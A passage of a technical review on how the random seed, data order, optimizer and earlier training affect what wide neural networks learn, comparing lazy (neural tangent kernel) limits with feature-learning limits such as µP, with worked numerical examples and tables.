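One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the initial network and train the difference f(x) − f₀(x) to match the data. This difference starts at zero for every seed, so in the worked example every seed ends at 0.933. The subtraction has to be in place before training starts, because subtracting f₀ from a network that already fits the data would change its training outputs from Y to Y − f₀(X). Pairing each neuron with a twin of opposite sign, as Chizat and colleagues did, has the same effect.

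Another option is to average the outputs of M independently initialized networks, which reduces the standard deviation of the prediction by a factor of √M. In the output-layer example, it takes 31 networks to bring the spread down from 0.55 to 0.1. Each network in the ensemble still depends on its seed as much as before.

*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2024) reports that most recent papers on the theory remove the effect of the random initial output. They use a mirrored network, whose initial output is exactly zero, so that standard results on kernel regression apply. The paper finds that ordinary random initialization makes generalization much worse. With n training examples in d dimensions, the error can fall no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), so halving it takes about 20 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 20 billion times as much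 in 100. Real networks often learn well in far higher dimensions, and the paper concludes that NTK theory may not fully explain their performance. A proof that a lazy network learns well, or that its outcome is unique, may therefore depend on an initialization that practitioners rarely use.

### What earlier training passes on

For history dependence, the useful formula is the one for a single step. In the lazy limit, a gradient step on example (xₜ, yₜ) changes the output on every input x according to

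fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − ηK(x, xₜ) L′(fₜ(xₜ), yₜ)

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The kernel never changes, so the current function, together with the learning rate, the loss and the next example, determines the next function. Two runs that compute the same function on all inputs will go on computing the same function if they receive the same further training, whatever happened to them before. In a network that learns features, the hidden features can carry history as well.

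The current function can still hold a great deal of history, but much of it disappears in later training. Let g be the function at the start of the final phase of training. The end point is the formula above with g in place of f₀:

f_∞(x) = b·Y + [g(x) − b·g(X)]

A step on training example xᵢ adds a multiple of K(·, xᵢ) to the function, which changes g(x) by that multiple of K(x, xᵢ). It changes b·g(X) by the same amount, because b·K(X, xᵢ) = K(x, xᵢ) by the definition of b, so the remainder in brackets stays the same. Earlier training on inputs that are also in the final training set therefore has no effect on the end point, even if the earlier labels were wrong.

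The table applies this to the worked example. In every row, the final phase trains to convergence on the two original examples.

| Before the final phase | Output on the new input at that point | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero initial function, no earlier training | 0 | 0.933 |
| Zero initial function, then training on the two examples with their labels swapped | −0.267 | 0.933 |
| Zero initial function, then training on the new input with label 2 | 2 | 1.547 |
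| Random initial function (0.3, −0.2 and 0.4), no earlier training | 0.4 | 1.000 |

In the third row, earlier training raised the output on the new input to 2 and the outputs on the training inputs to 1.6 and 0.4. Correcting those two outputs lowers the output on the new input only to 1.547, because the final phase has no example that would correct the rest.

The surviving effect is 0.307 per unit of the earlier label, which equals the variance across seeds when only the output layer trains. Both come from the expression K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x). It measures how much of the new input's gradient is perpendicular to the gradients of all the training examples, and training cannot move the weights in those perpendicular directions. Adding training examples can lower this quantity but never raise it. It would be 0.36 with only the first example, and the second lowers it to 0.307. The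 seed and earlier training therefore most affect outputs on inputs unlike anything in the final training set, which is where people worried about unexpected generalization would most like the outcome not to depend on either.

In the lazy limit, an early intervention that only relabels, reweights or reorders examples from the final training set has no lasting effect if plain gradient descent then converges on all of them. An intervention that uses other inputs usually has a lasting effect, and one that moves the weights directly, such as a temporary L1 penalty, can have one too.

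### Choices that change the route but not the end

Some details of the training procedure change the path without affecting the end point. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the argument for models that are linear in their weights and have more weights than training examples. Every gradient step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, and only one total change of this kind fits all the data, so training must end there if it converges to zero loss.

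The argument holds for any sequence of step sizes that leads to zero loss. It also holds for stochastic gradients, because a random batch still contributes only combinations of training inputs. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, so it too produces only such combinations. Gunasekar and colleagues state the momentum result for weights that start at zero, and it carries over to a linearized network if the variables are the changes in the weights, which do start at zero. Squared loss and Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, also lead to the same end point, because both are zero only when the outputs are correct.

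In the worked example, the order of the data affects the predictions during training but not their limit. Suppose training starts from a zero function and alternates between the two examples, fitting each one exactly before moving to the other. If it starts with x₁, the predictions on the new input after successive passes through both examples are 0.700, 0.875 and 0.919. If it starts with x₂, they are 0.800, 0.900 and 0.925. Both sequences converge to 0.933.

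All this depends on the model being linear in its weights. Gunasekar and colleagues discuss a model whose weight matrix is the product of two matrices, both trained by gradient descent. This model can compute the same functions as the original linear model, but under squared loss, where training ends depends on both the initialization and the step size.

### Stopping early and training on tasks in sequence

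The order of the examples matters again if training stops before it converges. After one pass in the alternating example, the two orders give 0.700 and 0.800.

Earlier training on wrong labels can also affect the predictions of a run that stops early. After training with the swapped labels, the final phase starts from outputs of 0 and 1 on the two training inputs instead of 0 and 0. At time 2, the prediction on the new input is 0.492, compared with 0.696 in a run without the earlier phase. At time 5, the two predictions are 0.835 and 0.884. The gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. On real data these can be thousands of times smaller than the largest, so a run may look finished because nearly all its loss is gone, even though some effects of the earlier training have barely shrunk.

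Training on tasks in sequence has the same effect for a different reason: the final phase may converge completely, but only on its own data. If training fits x₁ first and then x₂ alone, the output on x₁ falls from 1 to 0.75, because the two inputs have a kernel value of 0.5 and correcting the output on one changes the output on the other. In the reverse order, the output on x₂ ends at 0.5 instead of 0. Neither sequence reaches the function that joint training would find, even with more steps on the last task. A network with a fixed kernel can therefore still lose earlier learning, and its final function can still depend on the order of tasks. Mixing the earlier examples back into the final phase removes both problems.

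### Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient

People seldom train large networks with plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients, so weights with small gradients still move by a useful amount. On the first step, this amounts to moving every weight the same distance in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

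The argument for linear models fails under sign descent, which makes every step this way. For example, a linear model might have three weights that start at zero and two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with correct output 1. One run trains on these labels from the start. Another first fits the same inputs with the second label set to −1, then switches to the correct label. With very small steps, the results are as follows.

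| Optimizer | Final weights without the wrong label | Final weights after the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) |
| Sign descent | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0, 1) |

All four results fit the training data. On the new input (1, 0, 0), gradient descent gives 1/3 with either history, but sign descent gives 1/2 or 0 depending on the history. The gradient is a combination of the training inputs, but the vector of its signs may not be, so sign descent can move the weights in directions that fitting the training data never corrects.

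Step size can have a similar effect. Gunasekar and colleagues study a version of natural gradient descent that multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight itself. In their example, the only training input is (1, 2), its correct output is 1, and the weights start at (1, 1). Under squared loss, infinitesimal steps lead to (0.5, 0.25), while one step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.2), which also fits. They prove that after a first step of almost any size, the run does not end at (0.5, 0.25), even if all later steps are infinitesimal. They obtain a related result for mirror descent, which applies its steps to transformed weights, such as their logarithms. Using one form of momentum on the first step alone can also change which solution the run reaches. In these models, which have two weights and one training example, a brief early change has a lasting effect.

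*Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) extends the lazy limit to a broad class of such optimizers. The rule for updating the function still stays fixed during training, but it uses a nonlinear operator instead of a kernel. Each step applies this operator to the current errors to get the change in the outputs. Under sign descent, earlier training still affects later training only through the current function. But batch size matters more than it does under gradient descent, because large batches are no longer equivalent to small ones with a very small learning rate.

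Adam's running averages carry the errors from every earlier step into the operator. Two lazy networks that compute the same function can therefore respond differently to the same next batch. Adam gives exponentially less weight to older gradients, so this direct influence fades, but the changes it has already made to the function may persist. The initial function is still the only source of randomness in the limit.

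### Losses that never reach a minimum

In theory, classification losses can remove the effects of the seed and the training history, which squared loss does not. Under the exponential loss e^(−yf(x)), with labels y of 1 or −1, the loss keeps falling as long as the correct outputs keep growing, so the weights never converge. Their direction still can, and for a linear classifier the direction alone determines the class each input gets. Gunasekar and colleagues describe an earlier result that, for almost all data sets a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This holds for any starting weights and any bounded step size with which gradient descent minimizes the loss.

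The outputs grow very slowly, however. For a single example with a kernel value of 1 and an initial output of zero, the output at time t is log(1 + t), which reaches 10 at t of about 22,000 and 20 at about 485 million. If the initial functions from two seeds differ by 1 at some new input, that difference is still a tenth of the output on the training example at the first of these times and a twentieth at the second. Differences between seeds can therefore remain visible for as long as anyone is likely to train.

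The choice of optimizer still matters in this setting. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports that momentum does not qualitatively change the bias of gradient descent, but that AdaGrad and Adam do. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that under exponential loss this sum stays finite, so the earliest gradients' share of it never shrinks to zero, and the limiting direction depends on the initialization and the step size.

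### Pretraining leaves no useful features

Pretraining is the most important kind of history in current practice. Developers train a network on one large task and then reuse it for others, often by training a new output layer on its hidden features. Yang and Hu proved that in the lazy limit, reusing a network this way is no better than starting from random weights.

Their theorem compares two networks. One trains on task A for any fixed number of steps, has its output layer replaced with a new random one, and then trains on task B. The other trains only on task B. As the width grows, the difference between their outputs goes to zero on every input, at every step of training on B. This holds whether training on B adjusts the whole network or only the new part, and also if the output layer is replaced with a new multilayer network.

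The reason is the cancellation described in the previous section. Pretraining makes tiny changes to the hidden neurons, and these add up only because they all push the output the same way through the original output weights. New output weights have signs unrelated to the changes, so most of the changes cancel. With 10,000 neurons, their total effect is about 0.01 instead of 1. In an experiment with Word2Vec, a method for learning vectors that represent words, Yang and Hu found that the lazy limit's vectors for American cities and states were essentially random.

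Yang and Littwin extend the theorem to Adam and similar optimizers, so a nonlinear update rule does not rescue pretraining in this limit.

The result does not apply when the network keeps its trained output layer. Training on the second task then starts from the function learned on the first, which can affect the outcome. Yang and Hu tested this case on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, where a network must adapt to new characters from a few examples of each. Pretraining could help the lazy limit here, but the limit still performed far worse than an infinitely wide network that learned features.

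## Feature learning at infinite width: a deterministic outcome that depends on the path

An infinitely wide network can also learn features if its initial weights and learning rates scale with width differently than in the standard lazy limit. Its trained function then no longer varies with the random initial weights, so in that respect training is more predictable than in the lazy limit. But the outcome can depend on the path training takes, because the current function no longer determines the next step by itself.

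### One gradient step under two scalings

The lazy network of the earlier sections has a factor of 1/√m in front of its sum over neurons. The mean-field network has 1/m instead:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

The smaller factor also shrinks the gradients, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to m for training to keep changing the output as the network widens. The mean-field learning rate is therefore ηm, where η does not depend on the width.

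Suppose both networks take one step on an input x of length 1. Write e = f(x) − y for the error and hⱼ = wⱼ · x for the number that neuron j passes through its nonlinearity. The step changes this number as follows:

- Lazy scaling: Δhⱼ = −(η/√m) e aⱼ σ′(hⱼ)
- Mean-field scaling: Δhⱼ = −η e aⱼ σ′(hⱼ)

Each hidden neuron moves by order 1/√m in the lazy network and by order 1 in the mean-field network. To first order, these movements change the output by the same amount in both networks, because a lazy neuron moves √m times less but its contribution to the output is scaled by a factor √m times larger.

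The table shows the step for four ReLU neurons when η = 0.5, e = −1 and m = 10,000.

| Output weight a | h before the step | h after, lazy | h after, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.805 | 1.3 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.795 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.79 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In the mean-field network, the neuron with output weight −2 stops responding to x because h has turned negative, while in the lazy network the same neurons respond to x as before.

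A higher learning rate would not fix this in the lazy network. Multiplying it by √m would move the hidden layer by order 1, but the output would then change by order √m, which is 100 at this width. The mean-field network's hidden layer can move that far without changing the output so much because its output factor is small.

Yang and Hu study the feature kernel, which is the average over neurons of σ(h(x))σ(h(x′)) for two inputs x and x′. Training changes this kernel in the mean-field limit but not in the lazy limit. A new output layer trained on frozen features depends on pretraining only through this kernel, so it can benefit from pretraining in the mean-field limit but not in the lazy limit.

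### The network as a population of neurons

With a factor of 1/m, the output is an average over neurons. Each neuron is a point with coordinates (a, w), and the network is a cloud of such points. A step on the example (x, y) moves every point by the same rule:

a ← a − η e σ(w · x)

w ← w − η e a σ′(w · x) x

The other neurons enter this rule only through the shared error e. At the start, the neurons are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average output approaches a fixed value as m grows, and so does the error. Once the error is fixed, each neuron's next position depends only on its present one. After the step, the neurons are again effectively independent draws, now from a slightly different distribution, so the same argument applies to the next step.

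Yang and Hu prove that this works for any number of training steps that does not grow with the width. The seed sets where each neuron starts, but the initial distribution and the sequence of training examples determine the distribution at every later step, and the output depends only on that distribution.

Simon and colleagues trace the idea to work on shallow networks by Mei and colleagues, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Chizat and Bach. Those studies mostly treat time as continuous, so a differential equation describes how the cloud moves. Yang and Hu keep the discrete steps of real training, and step size matters for path dependence.

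### Deeper networks

Using the factor 1/m in every layer above the first does not work in deep networks, because the signal fades from layer to layer. Each neuron in a middle layer adds up m terms of order 1/m with random signs, so its total is only about 1/√m. Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021), in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, study networks with four or more layers of weights and the usual zero-mean random initialization. They prove that if the learning rates are constant over time, the function either stays at its initial value or explodes.

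One of their remedies is to multiply the learning rate by a power of m for the first step only. The network then moves away from its starting point and learns normally. This is an extreme case of history dependence, since a change to the first step alone determines whether the network learns at all.

The maximal update parametrization (µP) avoids the problem by keeping the middle layers' initial weights at their usual size. The table compares it with the lazy scaling. The learning rates in the table apply to the weights as the network uses them, after any scaling factors.

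| Layer | Initial weight size, lazy | Initial weight size, µP | Learning rate, lazy | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | m |
| Middle | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1/m | 1 |
| Last | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |

µP starts with smaller output weights and trains the layers below them m times as fast. With one hidden layer it reduces to the mean-field scaling. Yang and Hu prove that within their family of scalings, µP is the only stable one in which every layer contributes as much as it can to the change in the function. Under other feature-learning scalings, some layers effectively keep their initial weights.

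A population of independent neurons is not enough to describe a deep network, because each neuron in a middle layer receives input from all the neurons in the layer below. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, review dynamical mean-field theory, a description from physics that tracks the network's outputs and two kernels per layer. For each pair of inputs, one kernel measures how similar the activations are, and the other measures how similar the backpropagated gradient signals are.

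At infinite width, these quantities take fixed values, and each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from a single random process. The process depends on the kernels, which are averages over the process, so one has to solve for both together. The theory also has an adjustable feature-learning strength γ, which acts as the inverse of the output scale. Letting γ go to zero gives the lazy limit, and a fixed positive γ gives µP. Finite networks fluctuate around the solution by about 1/√m.

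### Either features or a kernel

These scalings could be two points on a continuum of infinite-width limits, with partly lazy ones in between. Yang and Hu prove that, for a large family of scalings, no such intermediate limits exist. A member of the family sets three things as powers of the width: a multiplier for each layer's weights, the size of each layer's initial weights, and the learning rate. The theorem concerns members that satisfy two conditions:

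- Stability: hidden activations start at order-one size, and neither they nor the outputs grow without bound as the width increases.
- Nontriviality: training changes the function in the limit.

Every such scaling either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent, the update rule with a fixed kernel from the previous section, but not both. Training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by about m^(−r), and the exponent r determines which of the two happens. Stability rules out negative r. The limit learns features if r = 0 and follows kernel gradient descent if r > 0, as in the NTK scaling, where r = ½.

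The division between lazy training and feature learning is sharp only at infinite width, and a finite network can lie anywhere between the two. If r = 0.1, the infinitely wide network is lazy, but the activations in a network of width 10,000 still change by an amount of order 0.4, which is hardly lazy.

The theorem does not follow from the definitions alone, because "kernel" describes how the function changes and "features" describes how the hidden layer changes. Yang and Hu give an example where the kernel stays fixed while the features change. If a one-hidden-layer network has no nonlinearity and only its first layer trains, the output is linear in the trained weights, so the kernel is fixed. The hidden activations can still move by an order-one amount.

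The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the nonlinearity is tanh or a close, smooth approximation of the ReLU. It also assumes a fully connected network, stochastic gradient descent, a loss with a continuous derivative, and a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for nonlinearities in general but do not prove it. Their equations for the limits hold under much weaker assumptions.

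The default scaling in common software falls in the kernel regime, because it is stable only if the learning rate shrinks as 1/m. Yet networks trained with that scaling learn features in practice. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests, plausibly, that this happens because real networks have finite width and people train them with larger steps than the limit allows.

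### Why every seed gives the same function

In this family, a network that learns features must start from the zero function, because training aligns the hidden activations with the output weights. Once each of the m activations has moved by an order-one amount in the direction set by its output weight, their contributions to the output add up instead of cancelling. The output then stays bounded only if the output weights are no larger than about 1/m. Before training, the contributions have random signs, so the initial output is at most about √m × 1/m = 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens.

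In the standard lazy limit, only the random initial function differed between seeds. A feature-learning limit doesn't have this source of randomness, and Yang and Hu prove that its trained function is deterministic for any given sequence of training examples. In the previous section's output-layer example, about 22 per cent of seeds disagreed with the rest about the class of a new input. In a feature-learning limit, no seeds disagree about an input unless its output is exactly on the boundary between classes.

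Whether a network learns features is a separate question from whether different seeds give the same result. Pairing neurons with opposite twins makes the lazy limit start from zero too, and it is then as deterministic as the feature-learning limit.

Because the limit is deterministic, training also can't be treated as updating a prior over functions, the simplification Hebbar and Hubinger had hoped for. Every seed starts from the same function, so the data has no spread of initial functions to narrow down. Yang and Hu conclude that these limits are incompatible with any Bayesian perspective.

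The theorem still allows real runs to differ for two reasons. One is the order of the data, which the seed usually sets as well. The theorem holds for a given sequence of examples, and seeds that shuffle the data differently produce different sequences. If plain gradient descent converges on all the examples, the trained lazy network does not depend on their order, but a feature-learning network may.

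The other is the length of training. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) states that predictions become exactly deterministic as the width grows to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed. Suppose two seeds of a network with 10,000 neurons differ by 0.01 at the start, and the difference doubles every 100 steps. After about 660 steps it would be of order 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because for any fixed number of steps, a wide enough network would keep the difference small.

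Yang and Hu checked their equations against networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, with 100 random initializations for each. The losses of the finite networks agreed with the calculated limits, but converged more slowly with a quadratic nonlinearity than in a linear network. The comparison covered only a few training steps, so it provides little evidence about how runs with different seeds diverge over long training.

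### Hidden features carry history

Under plain gradient descent, two lazy networks that compute the same function respond identically to the same next training example. Yang and Hu give a simple counterexample for feature-learning limits. At the start of training, the network computes the zero function, and an ordinary gradient step changes that function. If earlier training with a very large learning rate has pushed every ReLU unit into the region where it outputs zero, the network also computes the zero function. But the slope of each ReLU is zero in that region, so the same step leaves the network unchanged.

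The two networks compute the same function and are trained on the same next example, but only one can learn from it. Their hidden units differ in ways that do not show up in the output.

Less drastic differences are possible because many populations of neurons compute the same function. For example, a population of twinned neurons outputs zero whatever its input weights are. One such population might respond mainly to the first coordinate of the input and another mainly to the second, so they would learn different things from the same example.

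*Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026), a preprint on networks with one hidden layer, gives a general condition. Two populations compute the same function exactly when their "active components" agree up to the symmetries of the architecture. The condition does not restrict the remaining components.

A network without a nonlinearity shows the effect in numbers. Suppose it has one hidden layer and takes a single number x as input. Yang and Hu show that its infinite-width limit reduces to a few coefficients, because every neuron's weights remain the same mixture of their initial values a₀ and w₀:

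a = p a₀ + q w₀, w = q a₀ + p w₀

At the start, p = 1 and q = 0. Averaging over the population gives f(x) = 2pqx. A training step on the example (x, y) changes p to p + gq and q to q + gp, where g = η(y − f(x))x. The next step therefore depends on p and q separately, although the function depends only on their product.

The table follows three steps on the input 1 with η = 0.25. The last column shows the slope in the lazy limit, starting from a zero function.

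| Step | Label | p | q | Slope with feature learning | Slope in the lazy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.5 |

After two steps, both networks compute the zero function again. The lazy network then responds to the third example as an untrained network would, raising its slope to 0.5. The feature-learning network raises its slope to only 0.281, because p has fallen to 0.75.

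With two input coordinates, this difference can remain in the final function. Suppose the first two steps use the input (1, 0), and the network then trains to convergence, in very small steps, on the single example from the first section, with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. Its output on (1, 0) ends at 0.874, compared with 1 if the first two steps are skipped, even though the function was zero everywhere after those steps. The first two steps weakened the neurons' response to the first coordinate, so the final phase relies more on the second. In a lazy network with the same history, the output on (1, 0) ends at 1.

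Every seed gives 0.874, so a researcher who repeated this run with many seeds could wrongly infer that the two early steps made no difference. In this network, those steps affect the result because of their size. With very small steps, p would have returned to 1 as the slope returned to zero.

### The outcome has to be calculated step by step

In Yang and Hu's limit for networks with two hidden layers, the input to a second-layer neuron is a term from the initial weights plus a sum over all earlier training steps. Each step's contribution depends on the error at that step and on how similar the first layer's features at that step are to its current features. The lazy limit also sums past errors, but it weights them by a kernel fixed before training, so the sum simplifies to a formula for the end point.

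No such formula exists for feature-learning limits in general. Each step requires averages over the population, and the quantities being averaged nest the nonlinearity inside itself one more time than at the previous step. With a polynomial nonlinearity, one can in principle calculate the averages exactly, but the degree of the polynomial after t steps grows at least as fast as 2ᵗ, which is about a million for 20 steps. Estimating the averages by random sampling introduces errors that compound over time. For deeper networks, the calculation also needs memory that grows as t², because it must store how the features at each step relate to those at every other step.

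In infinite-width limits, variation between runs and the need to work out training stage by stage can each occur without the other, although Hebbar and Hubinger expected them to go together. The standard lazy limit has a formula for the end point of training, but the result still varies with the seed. In feature-learning limits, every seed gives the same result, but in general there is no formula for it. Both kinds of limit are idealizations, so they do not refute the guess that the two properties are correlated in practical networks, but a theory of training gives no general reason to expect that correlation.

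### Word2Vec and Omniglot

Because the calculation takes so much compute, Yang and Hu used linear networks with one hidden layer for their larger experiments. They could calculate the µP limit of these networks exactly, with a larger set of coefficients in place of p and q.

In the Word2Vec experiment, a network learned a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours in Wikipedia text. Yang and Hu tested the vectors on analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". They used text8, which has 100 million characters and about 71,000 different words, and the larger fil9, which has about 142,000 different words.

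| Network | Correct analogies, text8 | Correct analogies, fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| µP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| µP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| µP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |

The lazy limit scores zero because its word vectors keep their random initial values, so its answers are effectively random draws from the whole vocabulary.

In the Omniglot experiment, a pretrained network took 20 gradient steps on one example each of five handwritten characters, then classified new drawings of the same five. Guessing would score 20 per cent. The lazy limit of the linear network scored 41.68 per cent, while a µP network with only 8 hidden neurons scored 64.54 per cent. The µP limit scored higher still, and finite networks approached its accuracy from below as they widened.

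The linear µP limit also outperformed the lazy limit of a ReLU network, so feature learning helped more than a nonlinearity did on this task.

In both experiments, widening a µP network brought its accuracy closer to that of the infinite-width limit, whose outcome does not depend on the initial weights. This supports using the limit as a model of wide networks that learn features. The match in accuracy is weaker evidence about seed dependence, because two networks can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes.

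## When feature learning makes early training decisive, and when it does not

Hidden features can carry the effects of earlier training into the final function. How much this matters depends on how a feature develops after the network starts using it. In many networks, a partly learned feature gets larger gradients than an unused one, so later learning relies more on it.

### A network small enough to solve

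Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse this effect in a diagonal linear network, where each input coordinate has its own hidden units and does not mix with the others. With two inputs, the network computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

The function is linear in x but not in u and v, the parameters that gradient descent trains. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value a, so the initial function is zero. The value a acts as the output scale.

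With the loss ½(f(x) − y)² on a single example, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢxᵢ(y − f), dvᵢ/dt = −2vᵢxᵢ(y − f)

Let R be the error y − f accumulated over the run so far. Then uᵢ = a·e^(2xᵢR) and vᵢ = a·e^(−2xᵢR), and therefore

wᵢ = 2a² sinh(4xᵢR)

Here sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2, which is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. The product uᵢvᵢ stays at a² throughout, which makes it possible to write the speed of each weight in terms of the weight itself:

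dwᵢ/dt = 4xᵢ(y − f)√(wᵢ² + 4a⁴)

The square root scales how fast each coordinate learns. If a is large, the root is about 2a² for every coordinate, whatever the network has learned, and training is lazy. If a is small, the root is about |wᵢ|, so a coordinate learns in proportion to how much the network already uses it. With a = 0.01, a weight of 0.5 moves 2,500 times as fast as a weight of zero with the same input and error.

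Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and correct output 2. For large a, R stays small, the weights grow in proportion to the inputs, and training ends at (0.4, 0.8). For small a, R has to become large before the weights are big enough to fit the example. By then the exponential has made w₂ far larger than w₁, and training ends at (0, 1).

Both results fit the example. Among all the weights that fit it, the first has the smallest sum of squares and the second has the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours solutions that use few inputs. Woodworth and colleagues proved that for any a in between, training minimizes a penalty that interpolates between these two sums. Getting close to the second result can require an exponentially small a in this two-layer model, but a polynomially small one is enough with three or more layers.

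### The same network with a history

Now the network trains first on another example, A, with input (1, 0) and output 1, until it fits A. It then trains only on the original example, B. The table compares the final weights with those of a network trained only on B.

| Initial value a | B only | A, then B | Distance between the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (lazy limit) | (0.400, 0.800) | (1.200, 0.400) | 0.89 |
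| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | (1.221, 0.389) | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | (1.931, 0.035) | 2.05 |
| Small (sparse limit) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2.24 |

Training on A takes the weights to (1, 0) in every case. The lazy network then makes the smallest change that fits B, which raises both weights. In the small-a network, the first weight learns so much faster than the second that its change alone removes the remaining error. Earlier training changes the outcome in both regimes, but the shift is 2.5 times as large with feature learning.

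The small-a network also loses more of what it learned from A. The correct output on A's input is 1, but the small-a network ends at 2 and the lazy network at 1.2. Training on A and B together avoids this error in both regimes, because only the weights (1, 0.5) fit both examples.

The first phase can have this effect even if it stops early. In the next table, training on A stops when w₁ reaches the value in the first column, and training on B then runs to convergence.

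| w₁ when training on A stops | Final weights, lazy | Final weights, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.400, 0.800) | (0.010, 0.995) |
| 0.001 | (0.401, 0.800) | (0.098, 0.951) |
| 0.01 | (0.408, 0.796) | (0.781, 0.610) |
| 0.1 | (0.480, 0.760) | (1.926, 0.037) |
| 1 | (1.200, 0.400) | (1.999, 0.000) |

The lazy network's response is proportional to the amount of early training, whereas the feature-learning network's response has a threshold at about w₁ = a. While the network learns B, w₂ has to grow from about a² to 1, a factor of 1/a². The same error multiplies w₁ by only the square root of that factor, 1/a, because its input is half as large. If early training leaves w₁ well above a, it therefore reaches order one before w₂ does and removes the error that w₂ needs to grow. If w₁ is well below a, it is still small when w₂ has removed the error. At a = 0.01, w₁ reaches 0.1 in about half the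 time it needs to come within 1 per cent of its target, so most of the effect is present well before the network has learned A.

### What the network does forget

Some kinds of history have no effect on this network even when a is small. Suppose it first trains on B with the wrong label, −2, and then with the correct one. Both phases change only R, and the final weights depend on R alone, so they are again (0.010, 0.995). With several examples, each has its own accumulated error, and only one set of weights that the formula can produce fits them all. So if the steps are very small and training converges, mislabelling examples that stay in the final training set has no permanent effect, just as in the lazy limit.

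The wrong label does slow learning. With a = 0.01, w₂ takes 0.58 units of time to reach 0.5 from a fresh start, but 1.11 after the mislabelled phase ends. It has to shrink almost to zero and then grow again, and it changes slowly on both sides of zero. Stopping the run early could easily make the wrong label's effect look permanent.

Feature learning can even reduce history dependence. If the network first trains on input (0, 1) with output 0.5, the small-a network still ends at (0, 1) after training on B, because the early phase strengthened the weight that would have dominated anyway. The lazy network's endpoint shifts from (0.4, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.9).

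The details of the initialization also matter less when a is small. If the first coordinate starts at 2a instead of a, the lazy result changes from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5), while the small-a result remains (0, 1). Woodworth and colleagues prove the general result that the relative sizes of the initial weights affect the lazy limit and the intermediate cases but have no effect in the limit as a goes to zero. They saw the same pattern in ReLU networks of width 10,000 with a single input. Changing the balance between the layers changed the learned curve when the initialization was large, but when it was small, the network learned straight lines between the training points regardless of the balance.

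Training on A also amounts to changing the starting weights, and it has a strong effect. This is consistent with the theorem, which keeps the ratios between the initial weights fixed as a shrinks. Training on A makes u₁² about 1 while u₂² is still a², so their ratio grows without limit as a shrinks. A small initialization can therefore make a network insensitive to ordinary variation in its starting weights and very sensitive to a short period of early training.

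### When the data fix the order of learning

In deep linear networks with small initial weights, the data determine what the network learns first, although early random differences might be expected to do so if growth favours whatever is already large.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, study networks that multiply the input by two or more weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one in the outputs with some strength s. For two weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned initial weights, the network's strength q in each mode follows

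τ dq/dt = 2q(s − q)

where τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow while q is small, fast in the middle and slow again near s. The time to learn a mode is about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) if it starts at ε and training stops within ε of the target. With τ = 1 and all modes starting at one millionth, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 are half learned at times 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. The loss falls in steps, with plateaus between them.

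The waiting times depend only logarithmically on the starting weights. A tenfold head start brings the weakest of the three modes forward by 1.15, which is not nearly enough to overtake the next. If two modes had strengths 1 and 0.9, the same head start for the weaker one would reverse their order. As the initial weights shrink, the waiting times grow and such head starts matter less, so in the limit the order depends only on the strengths.

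The order doesn't affect the end point either. In this model, every stationary point other than the global minimum is a saddle, from which the loss can still fall. Training ends with as many of the strongest modes as the hidden layer can hold. One can thus predict a half-trained network both from the data and from another run, the combination that a single scale of path dependence cannot represent.

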